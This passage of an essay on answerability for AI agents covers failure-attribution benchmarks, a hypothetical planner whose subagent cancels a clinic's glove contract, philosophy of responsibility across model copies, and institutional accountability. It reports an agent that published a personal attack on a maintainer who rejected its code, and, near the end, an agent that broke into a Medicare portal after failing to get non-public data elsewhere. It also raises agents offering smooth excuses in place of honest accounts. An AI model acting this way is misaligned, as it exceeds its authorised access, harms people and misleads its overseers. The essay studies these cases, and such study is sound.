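*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called Who&When, built from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three human experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. The best language-model method for identifying the agent that made the error was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2 percent of the time.

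Results have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used an older model, GPT-4o, but had it trace how an error spread from step to step and then consider whether fixing a given step would have prevented the failure. The shorter records in the table average 9 steps and the longer ones 29.

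| Test on Who&When | Records | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each measure | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Shorter | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Longer | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o with error tracing | Shorter | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o with error tracing | Longer | 74.1% | 32.8% |

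Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the longer records are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28 of them. But the table clearly shows that models now usually identify the right agent and still miss the exact step on longer records about two-thirds of the time. Learning only that the buyer was at fault would not help the manager much, because she wants to know where its work went wrong and why.

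There may be no single correct answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently labeled 289 records and disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, whether a step counted as a mistake depended on whether the analyst thought the agents should have searched the web before writing code. The paper argues that models do much better when a test accepts several reasonable answers.

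The glove case could easily produce this kind of disagreement. A better brief would have saved the gloves, and so would a more careful buyer or a planner that checked for cancellations before accepting the savings report. The rule in Who&When selects the earliest of these mistakes, the brief. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the failure to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the mistake, and it selects the step where the agent missed it. So if the planner was supposed to review cancellations, this rule would select its failure to do so.

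These rules are meant to help developers decide what to fix, and they don't determine who owes the manager an answer. But a missed review would matter to the argument from the buyer's judgement. The planner itself decided to accept the report without checking it, and if it had checked, it might have been able to restore the contract before the clinic ran out of gloves.

### What the planner can find out

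The planner normally sees only the buyer's final report, which makes it much harder to tell which agent and which step caused a failure. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and other information that each agent had received. Their main method identified the right agent 65.9 percent of the time and the right step 30.3 percent of the time. Rerunning the system from a suspect step raised the accuracy for steps slightly, to 33.3 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the main method's accuracy fell to about 54 percent for agents and 17 percent for steps. The planner would have even less information, because it wouldn't have the buyer's intermediate outputs either.

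The planner might also be biased when it investigates a failure that it helped to cause. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that language models, like people, tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and others' failures on their traits. A planner with this bias might blame its own mistake on confusing records and the buyer's on carelessness.

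Other evidence suggests that an agent's distance from a defect can explain some apparent bias. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents belonging to several companies tried to find the source of a defect. In one set-up with three companies, GPT agents were right 13.4 percent of the time when the defect had started in their own company and 44.3 percent when it had started in another. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each agent's distance from the defect, so it may not reflect an attempt to avoid blame. Even with only one company, accuracy ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 percent depending on the defect's position. The planner could therefore misidentify the cause of the cancellation without trying to protect itself, but the manager would still get a wrong answer.

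A model may also have more relevant information than it reports. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick out the failing step from the internal activity of small models. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 percent of the shorter records, while the best result from asking the model was 14.3 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model knows more than it says, but the classifier learned from labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the model itself could have recognised the wrong step.

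Suppose the planner has only the buyer's final report. It can tell the manager that its subagent probably cancelled the contract to save money, that it doesn't know why the subagent overlooked the clinic, and that it will try to restore the deliveries. This answer may be honest, and it might be enough for strict answerability, which doesn't require a detailed explanation. But the manager would learn very little from it about how the clinic lost its gloves.

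With the buyer's full transcript, the planner might find that the buyer had seen the clinic's address, mistaken it for one of the group's own wards and concluded that another contract already covered it. The planner could then explain the mistake to the manager and look for other contracts the buyer had misread in the same way.

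## When the created agent is a copy of its creator

The planner and the buyer may well run on the same AI model. If so, the clinic's manager could object that the planner doesn't have to find out why the buyer cancelled the glove contract. She might say that they are the same AI, so the planner cancelled the contract itself and should be able to tell her why.

An *instance* is a single run of a model, with its own instructions and text to work from. Two instances of a model have the same weights but can have different instructions and memories. A fork is the only kind of instance that starts with its creator's whole conversation.

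Sharing a model can't be enough to make one instance answerable for what another does. Thousands of instances of the planner's model may be running at once, some writing software and others suggesting recipes, and nobody would ask the planner to justify another instance's bad recipe. A file of weights doesn't pursue a goal or choose anything until someone runs it with a task, and only one run considered the glove contract. The manager therefore couldn't reply that the model is the real agent and the instances only carry out its choices.

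### Responsibility for one's own acts

The manager's objection relies on the common assumption that people are responsible only for their own acts, and that an act is someone's own only if that person is identical with whoever did it. "Identical" here means being the same individual, not just being exactly alike, as two new coins can be.

In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought people were accountable only for what they could remember doing, because he took memory to be what makes someone the same person over time. Many later philosophers rejected his memory test but kept the connection between responsibility and identity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* reports widespread agreement that responsibility requires identity. Philosophers usually answer the apparent exceptions of parents and accomplices by saying that a parent is responsible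 only for letting the child misbehave, and an accomplice only for helping.

On this assumption, the manager is wrong about the planner. The planner can be waiting for a report while the buyer is writing it, so they are two individuals, however alike. The planner would be responsible for creating and briefing the buyer, but not for the cancellation.

### A bank robber who divides

Several philosophers reject the assumption because of a thought experiment about an operation. In *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, Khoury describes a bank robber, Bonnie, who plans to confuse the police by having surgeons put the two halves of her brain into two new bodies. The two resulting people, Lonnie and Ronnie, wake up with all her memories and personality traits, and both are delighted that the plan has worked.

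Lonnie and Ronnie can't both be identical with Bonnie, because then they would be identical with each other, and they are clearly two people. But it seems absurd that nobody is now responsible for Bonnie's crime. If the surgeons had thrown away Ronnie's half of the brain, Lonnie would seem fully to blame for the robbery, and Khoury can't see how Ronnie's survival could change that. So it seems that someone can be responsible for an act without being identical with the person who did it.

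One way to save the assumption is to treat people as spread out over time, much as roads are spread out over space. Two roads can share a stretch before they separate, and Lonnie and Ronnie could have been two people all along who shared Bonnie's body until the operation. Muñoz Corcuera (2023), in *Sobre la relación entre la responsabilidad moral y la identidad personal*, argues for a theory of this kind by appealing to the strong intuition that people are responsible only for their own acts. But the theory has the strange consequence that the number of people who robbed the bank would depend on whether Bonnie later had the operation.

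Even if the example refutes the assumption, it doesn't help the manager much. Lonnie and Ronnie inherit responsibility for something Bonnie did before the operation. If Lonnie robs another bank a week later, Ronnie isn't responsible for it. The buyer cancelled the glove contract after it had separated from the planner, so the cancellation is like Lonnie's later robbery. The example better supports holding the buyer answerable for what the planner did before they separated. If the buyer was a fork, it inherited the planner's decision to create it, and the manager might reasonably ask the buyer to justify that decision.

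### What might matter instead of identity

In "Responsibility Without Identity" (2012), David Shoemaker, whose three kinds of responsibility this report applies to the planner's case, also challenged the assumption. In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), he argues that owning an act is a relation between an agent and an act, while identity is a relation that an individual has only to itself. He thinks people own a past act if they still have the values and concerns that led to it. So a man who loses most of his memories and habits after a blow to the head could still own an earlier theft if he kept the greed that led to it.

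Shoemaker also gives examples that don't involve surgery. If five people rob a bank together, he thinks each is fully responsible for the robbery, including the one who waited in the car. If he ordered his children to smash a neighbour's valuables, the smashing would in his view be his act as well, because it depended directly on his will.

These examples could apply to the planner, but not because the buyer is a copy. The five robbers needn't resemble one another. Their agreement on the robbery is what matters, and the planner and the buyer had "agreed" only on lowering prices. The planner also gave no order to cancel. *The practical importance of personal identity* similarly argues that people are normally responsible only for themselves because they normally control only themselves directly, by deciding. The planner doesn't control the buyer in this way, even if they share a model. If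 the planner decided to keep the glove contract, it would still have to tell the buyer.

Khoury thinks responsibility for a past act depends on *psychological connectedness*. An earlier desire and a later one are connected if they have similar content and the first caused the second in the right way. Lonnie's and Ronnie's desires are strongly connected to those behind Bonnie's robbery. Khoury contrasts them with Red, a character in *The Shawshank Redemption* who committed a murder as a teenager and is a kind old man decades later. Red is the same person, but Khoury thinks he is less blameworthy than he was because he no longer has the attitudes that led to the murder. Khoury and Matheson also argue in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* that blameworthiness can diminish over time.

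Khoury holds that similarity isn't enough without the right causal link. The planner and the buyer may both be inclined to treat a cancelled contract as a saving, but they got this inclination from the same training, not from each other. The planner did cause the buyer's aim of lowering prices, by writing it into the brief, but the brief would connect them in the same way if the buyer ran on another company's model.

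Khoury also doubts that anyone can be responsible for what a separate agent does, and this doubt applies to copies as much as to any other agents. Suppose two planners write identical briefs for identical reasons, but only one planner's buyer cancels a contract. If that planner were more blameworthy than the other, the difference would be due only to luck. Khoury finds this as implausible as saying that a would-be murderer is less to blame because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. This argument won't persuade people who accept that luck can affect blame.

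Byrd's *The perfect murder* raises a different problem. If the same psychological relations determine both who survives and who is responsible, a contradiction seems to follow. Shoemaker may be able to avoid it, because he thinks survival and responsibility can depend on different relations.

### Quasi-responsibility and very short lives

Philosophers who wanted to define identity in terms of memory faced the objection that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory already depends on identity. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that they responded by introducing *quasi-memory*. A person quasi-remembers an experience if someone had it and it caused the person's present memory in the right way. Ordinary memory is the special case in which the person remembering is the one who had the experience.

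*Quasi-responsibility* can similarly be understood as the relation people ordinarily have to their own past acts, but without assuming that the person who bears it is the one who acted. Lonnie could then be quasi-responsible for the robbery, whether or not she is Bonnie. The idea is useful only if we can say what the relation involves, since responsibility for what others do may take a different form. *Personal Identity and Quasi-Responsibility* (2000) observes that people don't seem to hold one another responsible for what others do, or at least not "in the same way".

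Remembering an act isn't enough to make it one's own. If surgeons copied a thief's memory of a theft into an honest woman's brain, she would seem to remember stealing, but the theft still wouldn't be hers. So reading the buyer's transcript can't make the cancellation the planner's own act, however vividly the transcript describes it.

Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, supposes that each agent lasts only a few seconds. Nobody alive now would then have done anything last year, and Sebo accepts that in a narrow sense only the agent that did something is responsible for it. But people could still be responsible for past acts in other ways:

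- They could be *complicit* in an act if they shared the intention behind it.
- They could be *indirectly responsible* if they foreseeably caused or allowed it.
- They could be *criticizable* for having a character that would have led them to do the same.
- They could be *liable* for it, for example because they had agreed to take responsibility, as a president may have to apologise for a war that an earlier president started.

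Sebo's approach suits AI agents well because it doesn't require the manager to decide whether the planner that reads her letter is the same agent as the one that wrote the brief. But it doesn't make the planner directly responsible for the cancellation. Only criticizability depends on how alike the planner and the buyer are. The planner could be complicit, indirectly responsible or liable even if the buyer ran on an entirely different model.

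### Attributability across copies

Sebo illustrates criticizability with identical twins who have the same beliefs, desires and habits. Both drive home drunk one night. One arrives safely, and the other kills a child. Their family can reasonably criticize the first twin's character without blaming him for the death, because he would have done the same in his brother's place.

The manager could learn something about the planner from the buyer's cancellation in the same way. If the buyer ignored the clinic because its model cares little about outsiders, the planner probably cares little about them too, and disdain would be equally fitting towards both. In this sense attributability extends across copies, including copies that never had anything to do with gloves. An instance that runs for only ten minutes may have no lasting cares except those it shares with other instances, so if it has a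 character at all, much of that character probably belongs to the model.

The brief can also produce behaviour that looks like character. If the planner had told the buyer to save money whatever the consequences, the cancellation would be weak evidence of what other instances care about. The hospital group could test for this by giving fresh instances different briefs. If the instances cut off outsiders under nearly all of the briefs, the fault is probably in the model, and the manager has good reason to complain to its developers.

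### Judgement and regard in a single instance

Answerability doesn't extend so easily, because an agent can be disposed to make a judgement without having made it. The planner and the buyer have the same ability to weigh reasons, but only the buyer used it on the glove contract. Sebo's first twin can be answerable for driving drunk, because he decided to do that. But it would make no sense to ask him why he took the road where his brother hit the child, since he drove home another way.

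Accountability seems to work like answerability here. If the buyer read the clinic's name and treated its patients as unimportant, it showed a lack of regard for them. The planner may have shown a similar lack of regard when it wrote the brief, and the manager could be angry about that if the planner is a fitting target of anger. But if the planner did nothing like that and only would have treated the clinic as badly in the buyer's place, it hasn't yet slighted anyone. The manager still has reason to think less of it and to be wary of it, as the twins' family might be of the brother who got home safely.

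### Full memory or only a brief

Suppose the buyer starts as a fork of the planner. Before creating it, the planner read the contracts and concluded that any contract the group's wards don't use is a waste of money. The buyer remembers reaching this conclusion and cancels the glove contract because of it. The planner can answer for the cancellation because the buyer acted on a judgement the planner had already made. Both instances can defend that judgement as their own, much as Lonnie and Ronnie could both explain why Bonnie robbed the bank.

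Now suppose that an hour later the buyer, the planner's copy, finds the clinic's address and decides that the clinic can look after itself. The planner never made that judgement. Even a full shared memory makes the planner answerable only for what it decided before the copy was made, and the buyer may decide a great deal afterwards.

A buyer that starts with only a brief has none of the planner's earlier reasoning except what the brief contains. The planner can still answer for a cancellation the brief called for, but any other decision to cancel is the buyer's own, even though both run on the same model.

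If the buyer ran on another company's model but read the same brief, reasoned the same way and cancelled the same contract, the planner would have made the same judgements as it did with a copy, so it would be answerable for the same things. But its choice of brief may be harder to defend if the buyer is a copy, because the planner had better evidence of how the buyer would read it. If a planner knows that it tends to treat "lower the price" as permission to cancel, it should expect a copy to do the same.

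### Answering in the buyer's place

Since the planner tends to reason as the buyer does, it might offer to explain the cancellation itself, telling the manager, "The buyer probably cancelled because it saw no sign that the wards were using the gloves." This could easily be true and very helpful, but it is a prediction. A woman married for thirty years may know exactly why her husband sold the car, perhaps better than he does, but she doesn't justify the sale by explaining it.

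According to Hubbs, answering for an act means giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. Suppose the manager objects that a contract can be essential even if the wards never use it. If the planner was only predicting the buyer's reasons, it can agree with her and still be right about what the buyer thought, but if it was giving its own reasons, it has to defend them or change its mind.

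The planner could also say, "In the buyer's position I would have cancelled too, because unused contracts waste money." It is then giving its own reason for a judgement it is making now about an imagined situation, and the manager can ask it to defend that judgement. She still won't know whether the buyer acted for this reason, and the planner may be wrong about what it would have done, since models' reports about themselves are only partly reliable.

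The hospital group has better ways to find out. It could rerun the buyer's task with fresh instances, and if they cancel only when the records show no use by the wards, the planner has probably described the buyer's reason correctly. But this would be evidence about what such instances tend to do, not a record of one decision. The group could also load the buyer's complete transcript as an instance's own conversation, with the buyer's instructions and powers. That instance would be continuing the buyer's work, as Lonnie continues Bonnie's life. It would have a much better claim to speak for the buyer than the planner, which would only be a well-informed reader even if it received the same transcript as an attachment to its own conversation.

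### Endorsing the cancellation afterwards

After reading the transcript, the planner might tell the manager that the buyer was right. The planner is then answerable for approving of the cancellation, and the manager can ask it why saving $6,000 mattered more than her patients' safety. But its approval can't make it answerable for cancelling the contract. Someone who reads about a bank robbery and approves of it may deserve criticism for approving, but he isn't answerable for the robbery.

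Lonnie and Ronnie also endorse the robbery, and Khoury mentions this in explaining why they are responsible for it. But they inherited the attitudes that led Bonnie to rob the bank, whereas the planner's approval came after the cancellation and did not help cause it. Khoury considers a similar question about groups. A member's attitudes may have helped form the group's, for example through a vote, or the group may have instilled its attitudes in the member, and Khoury leaves open how much this difference matters. A planner that came to approve of the cancellation by reading the buyer's arguments would be more like the second kind of member, and it is hard to see how being persuaded to approve of an act could make the act one's own.

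The planner might instead condemn what the buyer did and say it now sees why it should have mentioned outside organisations in the brief. On Khoury's view, such a change, if real and lasting, could make the planner less blameworthy for the brief, if it was ever blameworthy. But the manager's question about the brief would make just as much sense. A parole board can still ask the elderly Red why he killed someone, and he may be able to answer more honestly than he could have as a teenager.

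## Who may demand an answer, and what may follow a bad one

If the elderly Red gives the parole board a bad answer, the board can keep him in prison. The clinic's manager has no such power over the planner. She can write to it, and it will probably reply, but if the reply is evasive or false, she has to turn to somebody else.

### Who has a claim to an answer

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, follow the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld and treat a claim to an answer as a power to oblige someone to respond. The manager has this power because whoever was in charge of the contracts had a duty to protect clinics like hers. She keeps it even if nobody can give her a good answer. If the hospital group has deleted the buyer's transcript, she can still demand an explanation, and the group has to tell her about the deletion.

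Other people have claims too, for different reasons.

| Who asks | Basis of the claim | What they can do about a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's manager | The cancellation harmed her clinic | Complain, publicise the case or sue the group |
| The purchasing director, who uses the planner | She gave it the task and relies on its work | Correct it or stop using it |
| The hospital group | It deployed the planner and has to explain itself to others | Limit the planner's powers, replace it or press its developer for changes |
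| A regulator | The law gives it authority over the group or the developer | Order changes or impose penalties |
| Another AI agent | Usually someone else's claim, which it passes on | Report to the people it works for |

They aren't all entitled to the same answer. The group can ask what every supplier charges, while the manager can ask only about matters that affect her clinic.

The case in the last row will probably become more common. If the clinic uses its own agent to order supplies, that agent might notice the missing delivery and ask the planner about it. The planner would owe the agent whatever it owes the clinic, but only if the agent really works for the clinic. A rival supplier's agent could send the same message to find out the group's prices, so the planner should be careful about accepting another agent's word that it speaks for the clinic.

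### Institutional accountability

Some of these people have a formal way to get an answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. We can call this *institutional accountability* to distinguish it from Shoemaker's accountability, which concerns anger and gratitude.

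Political scientists sometimes use "answerability" for the first step alone, as in *Introduction*, a chapter that sets out an "interactionist" view of accountability. This also differs from Shoemaker's sense, in which a person can be answerable for a decision that no forum will ever ask about.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) uses Magna Carta to illustrate the relationship. Under the 1215 charter, the barons of England were to elect 25 of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand that he put it right. If he refused, the 25 could use force. Kun thinks this threat was essential because a powerful actor can ignore the questions if there is no sanction.

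Kun applies the same steps to AI and adds a final step in which someone updates the AI system. He thinks the purpose of accountability is to protect people from future harm, and that rewards and punishments are only means to that end. He also distinguishes two grounds on which a forum can penalise an actor, refusing to answer and what the answer reveals.

Kun is less clear about who should answer. He sometimes describes the AI system itself as the agent that a forum questions and sanctions, and sometimes a "responsible party" behind it. In his main examples, people answer or fail to. One example is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company whose algorithm screened job applicants. Outside auditors checked whether the algorithm treated different groups fairly. The company's staff helped them with the code and had 30 days to fix any faults before the auditors published their findings.

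In Kun's other example, the Houston school district used a private company's algorithm to score teachers, and relied on the scores when it dismissed some and raised the pay of others. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm arrived at a score. The teachers won in court, but only about a decade after the district had started using the algorithm. If the hospital group rented the planner from a company that kept the planner's records secret, it could likewise owe the manager an answer that it had no way to give.

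### The objection that AI can't be accountable

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that better rules could not fix some failures of accountability. They treat being accountable as a status, like being a company director, that institutions give to those they expect to be able to perform the role. Whoever is accountable must justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. Nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse, so if an AI system is the only candidate, nobody can fill the role. Nguyen and colleagues call this *constitutive AI unaccountability*, because the arrangement itself makes accountability impossible.

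Nguyen and colleagues listed 20 conditions that can contribute to this, using 15 earlier papers and interviews with 27 people who work on AI. One is that agents start other agents, which can lengthen the chain of responsibility faster than anyone can trace it.

They found signs of 17 of the 20 conditions in one case. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had an apparently human identity on several websites, and for over a week nobody could identify who was running it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology and immediately went back to offering changes to other projects.

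The case was unusually bad, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one system and may have chosen an extreme one. But it is a good example of an answer without consequences. The agent apologised, which is often what a wronged person wants, but no forum could make anything follow from the apology.

Their argument about sanctions is less convincing. Bovens's definition requires only that an actor may face consequences, and losing the power to cancel contracts is a consequence for the planner, even if it feels nothing. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that a consequence has to matter to whoever bears it. That is fair if sanctions are meant to deter. King John had reason to fear the barons' army, while the planner that wrote the buyer's brief may have finished its session before anyone complained, and a new instance may have no record of the complaint. But Kun's purpose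 is to prevent future harm, and the group can do that by changing the planner, even if the change doesn't matter to it.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that where an AI system can't be accountable, governments should make people liable regardless of fault or restrict the system's use. Even if Nguyen and colleagues are right about AI systems, the clinic is in a different position from the volunteer, because the hospital group is easy to find, has money and can appear in court.

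### Demanding accounts without blame

Even if the planner isn't a fitting target of blame, it may still make sense to demand an account from it and act on what it reports. People do this with one another, and there is some evidence that it works.

Hanna Pickard's clinical model of "responsibility without blame" comes from her work in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders. When a patient has hurt someone, the staff and the other patients ask why, discuss what the patient could have done instead and agree on consequences. They try to avoid hostility because a patient who feels attacked is likely to leave or do more harm.

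A randomised trial of a community of this kind in Oxford, published in 2017, followed 70 people for two years. Those in the community became less aggressive towards themselves and others than those who received ordinary care, and were more satisfied with their treatment. They did not spend less time in hospital, the trial's main outcome measure. The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't isolate the effect of withholding blame.

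Aviation has a much larger system. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents. It removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the aviation regulator waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

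The clearest evidence comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase suggests that fear of punishment had kept controllers from reporting many mistakes, though it doesn't establish that flying became safer.

Some software companies, including Google and Etsy, use similar reviews after a failure. An engineer who has deleted a database by mistake describes what she saw and why the command seemed right. The reviewers then ask why a single command could delete so much. In surveys, software teams with more trusting cultures tend to perform better, though this could be partly because trust is easier when things are going well.

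All three practices depend on people who could be blamed. Pickard's colleagues withhold a response that the patient might deserve. The American waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the Danish law made it an offence not to report. Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, since reporting protects them from a penalty. Google's engineers start by assuming that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. That is reasonable for colleagues, but the manager doubts that it is true of the planner.

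The planner therefore can't take part in these practices as a pilot or patient does. If it can't merit resentment, the group isn't showing restraint by not resenting it. But one lesson from aviation still applies. If the developers marked the planner down in training for an honest "I didn't consider the clinic" but not for a smooth excuse, they would be teaching it to give excuses. In its experiment with confessions, OpenAI dealt with this by scoring the confession only for honesty. The Danish law similarly protected reports and punished failure to report.

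### What may follow a bad answer from the planner

The hospital group has four main ways to respond to the planner without blaming it. Once the group has checked the planner's answer, it can use that answer to help choose among them.

- *Correction.* The planner says it never looked for outside organisations that used the contracts. The group tells it to check every delivery address before it delegates.
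- *Narrower permissions.* The planner looked, but it can't reliably tell an outside clinic from one of the group's own wards. The group stops it from creating subagents that can cancel contracts.
- *Retraining.* The planner noticed the clinic and thought $6,000 mattered more, and it makes similar choices in most reruns. The problem is in what it treats as important, so a new rule about addresses probably wouldn't be enough.
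- *Withdrawal.* The planner's accounts keep contradicting the records. The group stops using it for work that people can't check in some other way.

If the purchasing director explains the mistake during one session, the planner may fully accept the correction but lose it when the session ends. So she has to put the correction in the planner's standing instructions, and she should check that the planner passes it on to the subagents it creates.

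These responses also need a different justification than blame does, since the group can narrow the planner's powers just because they are dangerous. Suppose the planner had written an excellent brief and the buyer had cancelled the contract anyway. The planner would have a good answer, but the group would still be wise to stop new subagents from cancelling anything until it knew what had gone wrong.

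### Responding to reasons or managing a machine

Strawson would probably have put all four responses under the objective attitude, in which we treat others as something to manage rather than reason with. If only these responses can follow a bad answer, it may seem pointless to call it an answer. An engineer who reads an error message and fixes the fault doesn't think the computer has justified itself.

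One difference between calling the planner to answer and managing it as a machine is whether its explanation could change what the group does. Suppose the planner explains that the purchasing director wanted the savings by Friday, which left no time to check 400 delivery addresses. If the group considers this and extends the deadline for the next task, it has accepted a reason and changed its own conduct. If it sends the planner for retraining without considering the explanation, it is managing a machine. Duff holds that those who call someone to answer must consider the answer seriously.

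Another difference is whether the planner can respond to the group's reasons. The director might tell it that a contract can be essential even if the group's own wards never use it. If the planner then writes better briefs for cases she didn't mention, such as shared ambulances or laboratory services, it has probably taken her point as a reason. If it only adds "gloves" to a list of things to leave alone, she has changed its behaviour without persuading it.

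Retraining is harder to classify. The group can choose what to change by examining the planner's reasons, but the training then changes the planner's judgement directly rather than by argument. Few people would accept this from an employer, but much of a child's upbringing also works this way, and it can produce an adult who weighs reasons well. So retraining the planner doesn't by itself show that the planner isn't answerable.

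People can also manage a risk and address someone's reasons at the same time. A hospital that doubts a surgeon's explanation of a death may stop her from operating while it discusses the case with her. It does this to protect its patients, and nobody would conclude that it has stopped treating her as a rational adult.

But if the planner can't weigh reasons at all, management is the only option. Its replies would still be worth reading, but only as evidence about a fault.

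### An abundance of people who can answer

Sparrow worried that an autonomous machine might do something terrible and leave nobody to hold responsible. Kiener's theory of strict answerability implies instead that many people would have to answer for it.

The two claims are compatible, because Sparrow was looking for someone to punish and Kiener is looking for people who owe an explanation. In the glove case, many people could owe an explanation even if there is no one to punish. The purchasing director chose the target of 8 percent. Someone approved the limit of $10,000. The developers rewarded savings during training, and others may have decided which powers a new subagent has by default. Each of them might have acted reasonably and still have something to explain to the clinic.

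Kiener's recent work with Baum and colleagues focuses on one of these people, the human principal who sets the terms on which an agent acts. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she has a duty to supervise. She couldn't have approved every message without giving up the benefit of having the agent.

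Baum and colleagues think she should control the agent by writing down in advance what it is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. They think she should then read its records regularly and revise these terms. The hospital group only partly met this standard, because it gave the planner a purpose and a financial limit but said nothing about outside clinics or when to ask.

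If a student complains, the research leader has to answer, even if her terms were excellent and she could not have foreseen the harm. She can defend the terms she set, or admit that they were poor and offer an excuse. She can also argue that the harm was outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of this is true, she can apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

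Shoemaker would object to this last claim, because he thinks answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The research leader may have had no chance to stop a particular message, but she had an earlier chance to guard against harms of that type. This reply seems sound, but a critic could say that she used the earlier chance well. If so, it is unclear what she has left to answer for beyond showing that she did.

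The agent's provider may also have to answer if the agent ignored clear terms. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that more for the provider means less for the research leader. They regard deciding whom to question first as a manageable problem. It probably is for the clinic, since the manager can start with the hospital group and leave the group to question its suppliers.

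Baum and colleagues' account doesn't yet cover the planner and the buyer, because they set aside cases where several agents interact and cases where the principal is an institution. The glove case is difficult because the planner wrote the buyer's terms, so no human set them. But the group could have guarded against the harm earlier by limiting which subagents the planner could create. If such an opportunity is enough to make the research leader answerable for a message she never saw, it should also make the group answerable for a brief it never saw.

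The many people who, on Kiener's view, owe an answer may also be of little use to someone who can't reach any of them. The person running the OpenClaw agent clearly owed the volunteer an answer, but nobody knew who that person was. Kiener's claim about who ought to answer doesn't settle whether anyone can make them, which is what Nguyen and colleagues' claim is about.

### Whom the EU's right to explanation binds

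Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. For example, if a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI system's assessment, the applicant can demand an explanation from the bank. The Act does not give the applicant that right against the system or the company that developed it.

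The right probably wouldn't help the clinic's manager. It covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those for hiring or judging whether people can repay a loan, and buying hospital supplies isn't on the list. The right is also limited to people seriously affected by a decision about them, and the group's decision was about a contract.

The Act does impose a design duty on developers. Baum and colleagues explain that Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and that Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary skills. Deployers may be unable to fulfil their duty unless providers fulfil theirs. For example, a bank can't explain a decision if the system's design leaves no usable record of it.

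### Whether an answering machine lets people off

The better the planner is at answering, the easier it may be for people to stop asking anyone else. The manager might receive a detailed, apologetic letter from the planner within a minute and feel that someone has taken responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues include this among their conditions. People may treat an AI system that seems human as the one to hold to account, and those who built or deployed it can encourage this.

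If Baum and colleagues are right that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, the planner's answer doesn't reduce what the group owes. But the volunteer's case suggests that people will sometimes behave as though it does, since some readers took the agent's side while the person running it stayed hidden.

The hospital group can reduce the danger by requiring a named person to send the reply. The planner can draft it and supply the records, but the purchasing director has to check it, say which decisions were hers and add what the group will do. She must also have the power to carry out what she promises. Nguyen and colleagues describe cases of *nominal responsibility*, in which the person who is formally responsible can't intervene. If the director could neither inspect the planner's subagents nor restore a contract, signing the letter would only make her another target for the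 manager's anger.

Preventing the planner from answering at all would be a mistake, because the planner may be the only source for some of what the manager wants to know. The director can explain why the group wanted savings, but not why the planner chose to let the buyer act alone.

### Who answered for the Medicare breach

A case from 2026 shows whom people turn to when an agent does harm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on documents that the Australian government released to parliament. According to the documents, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence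 that the agent had accessed patients' records.

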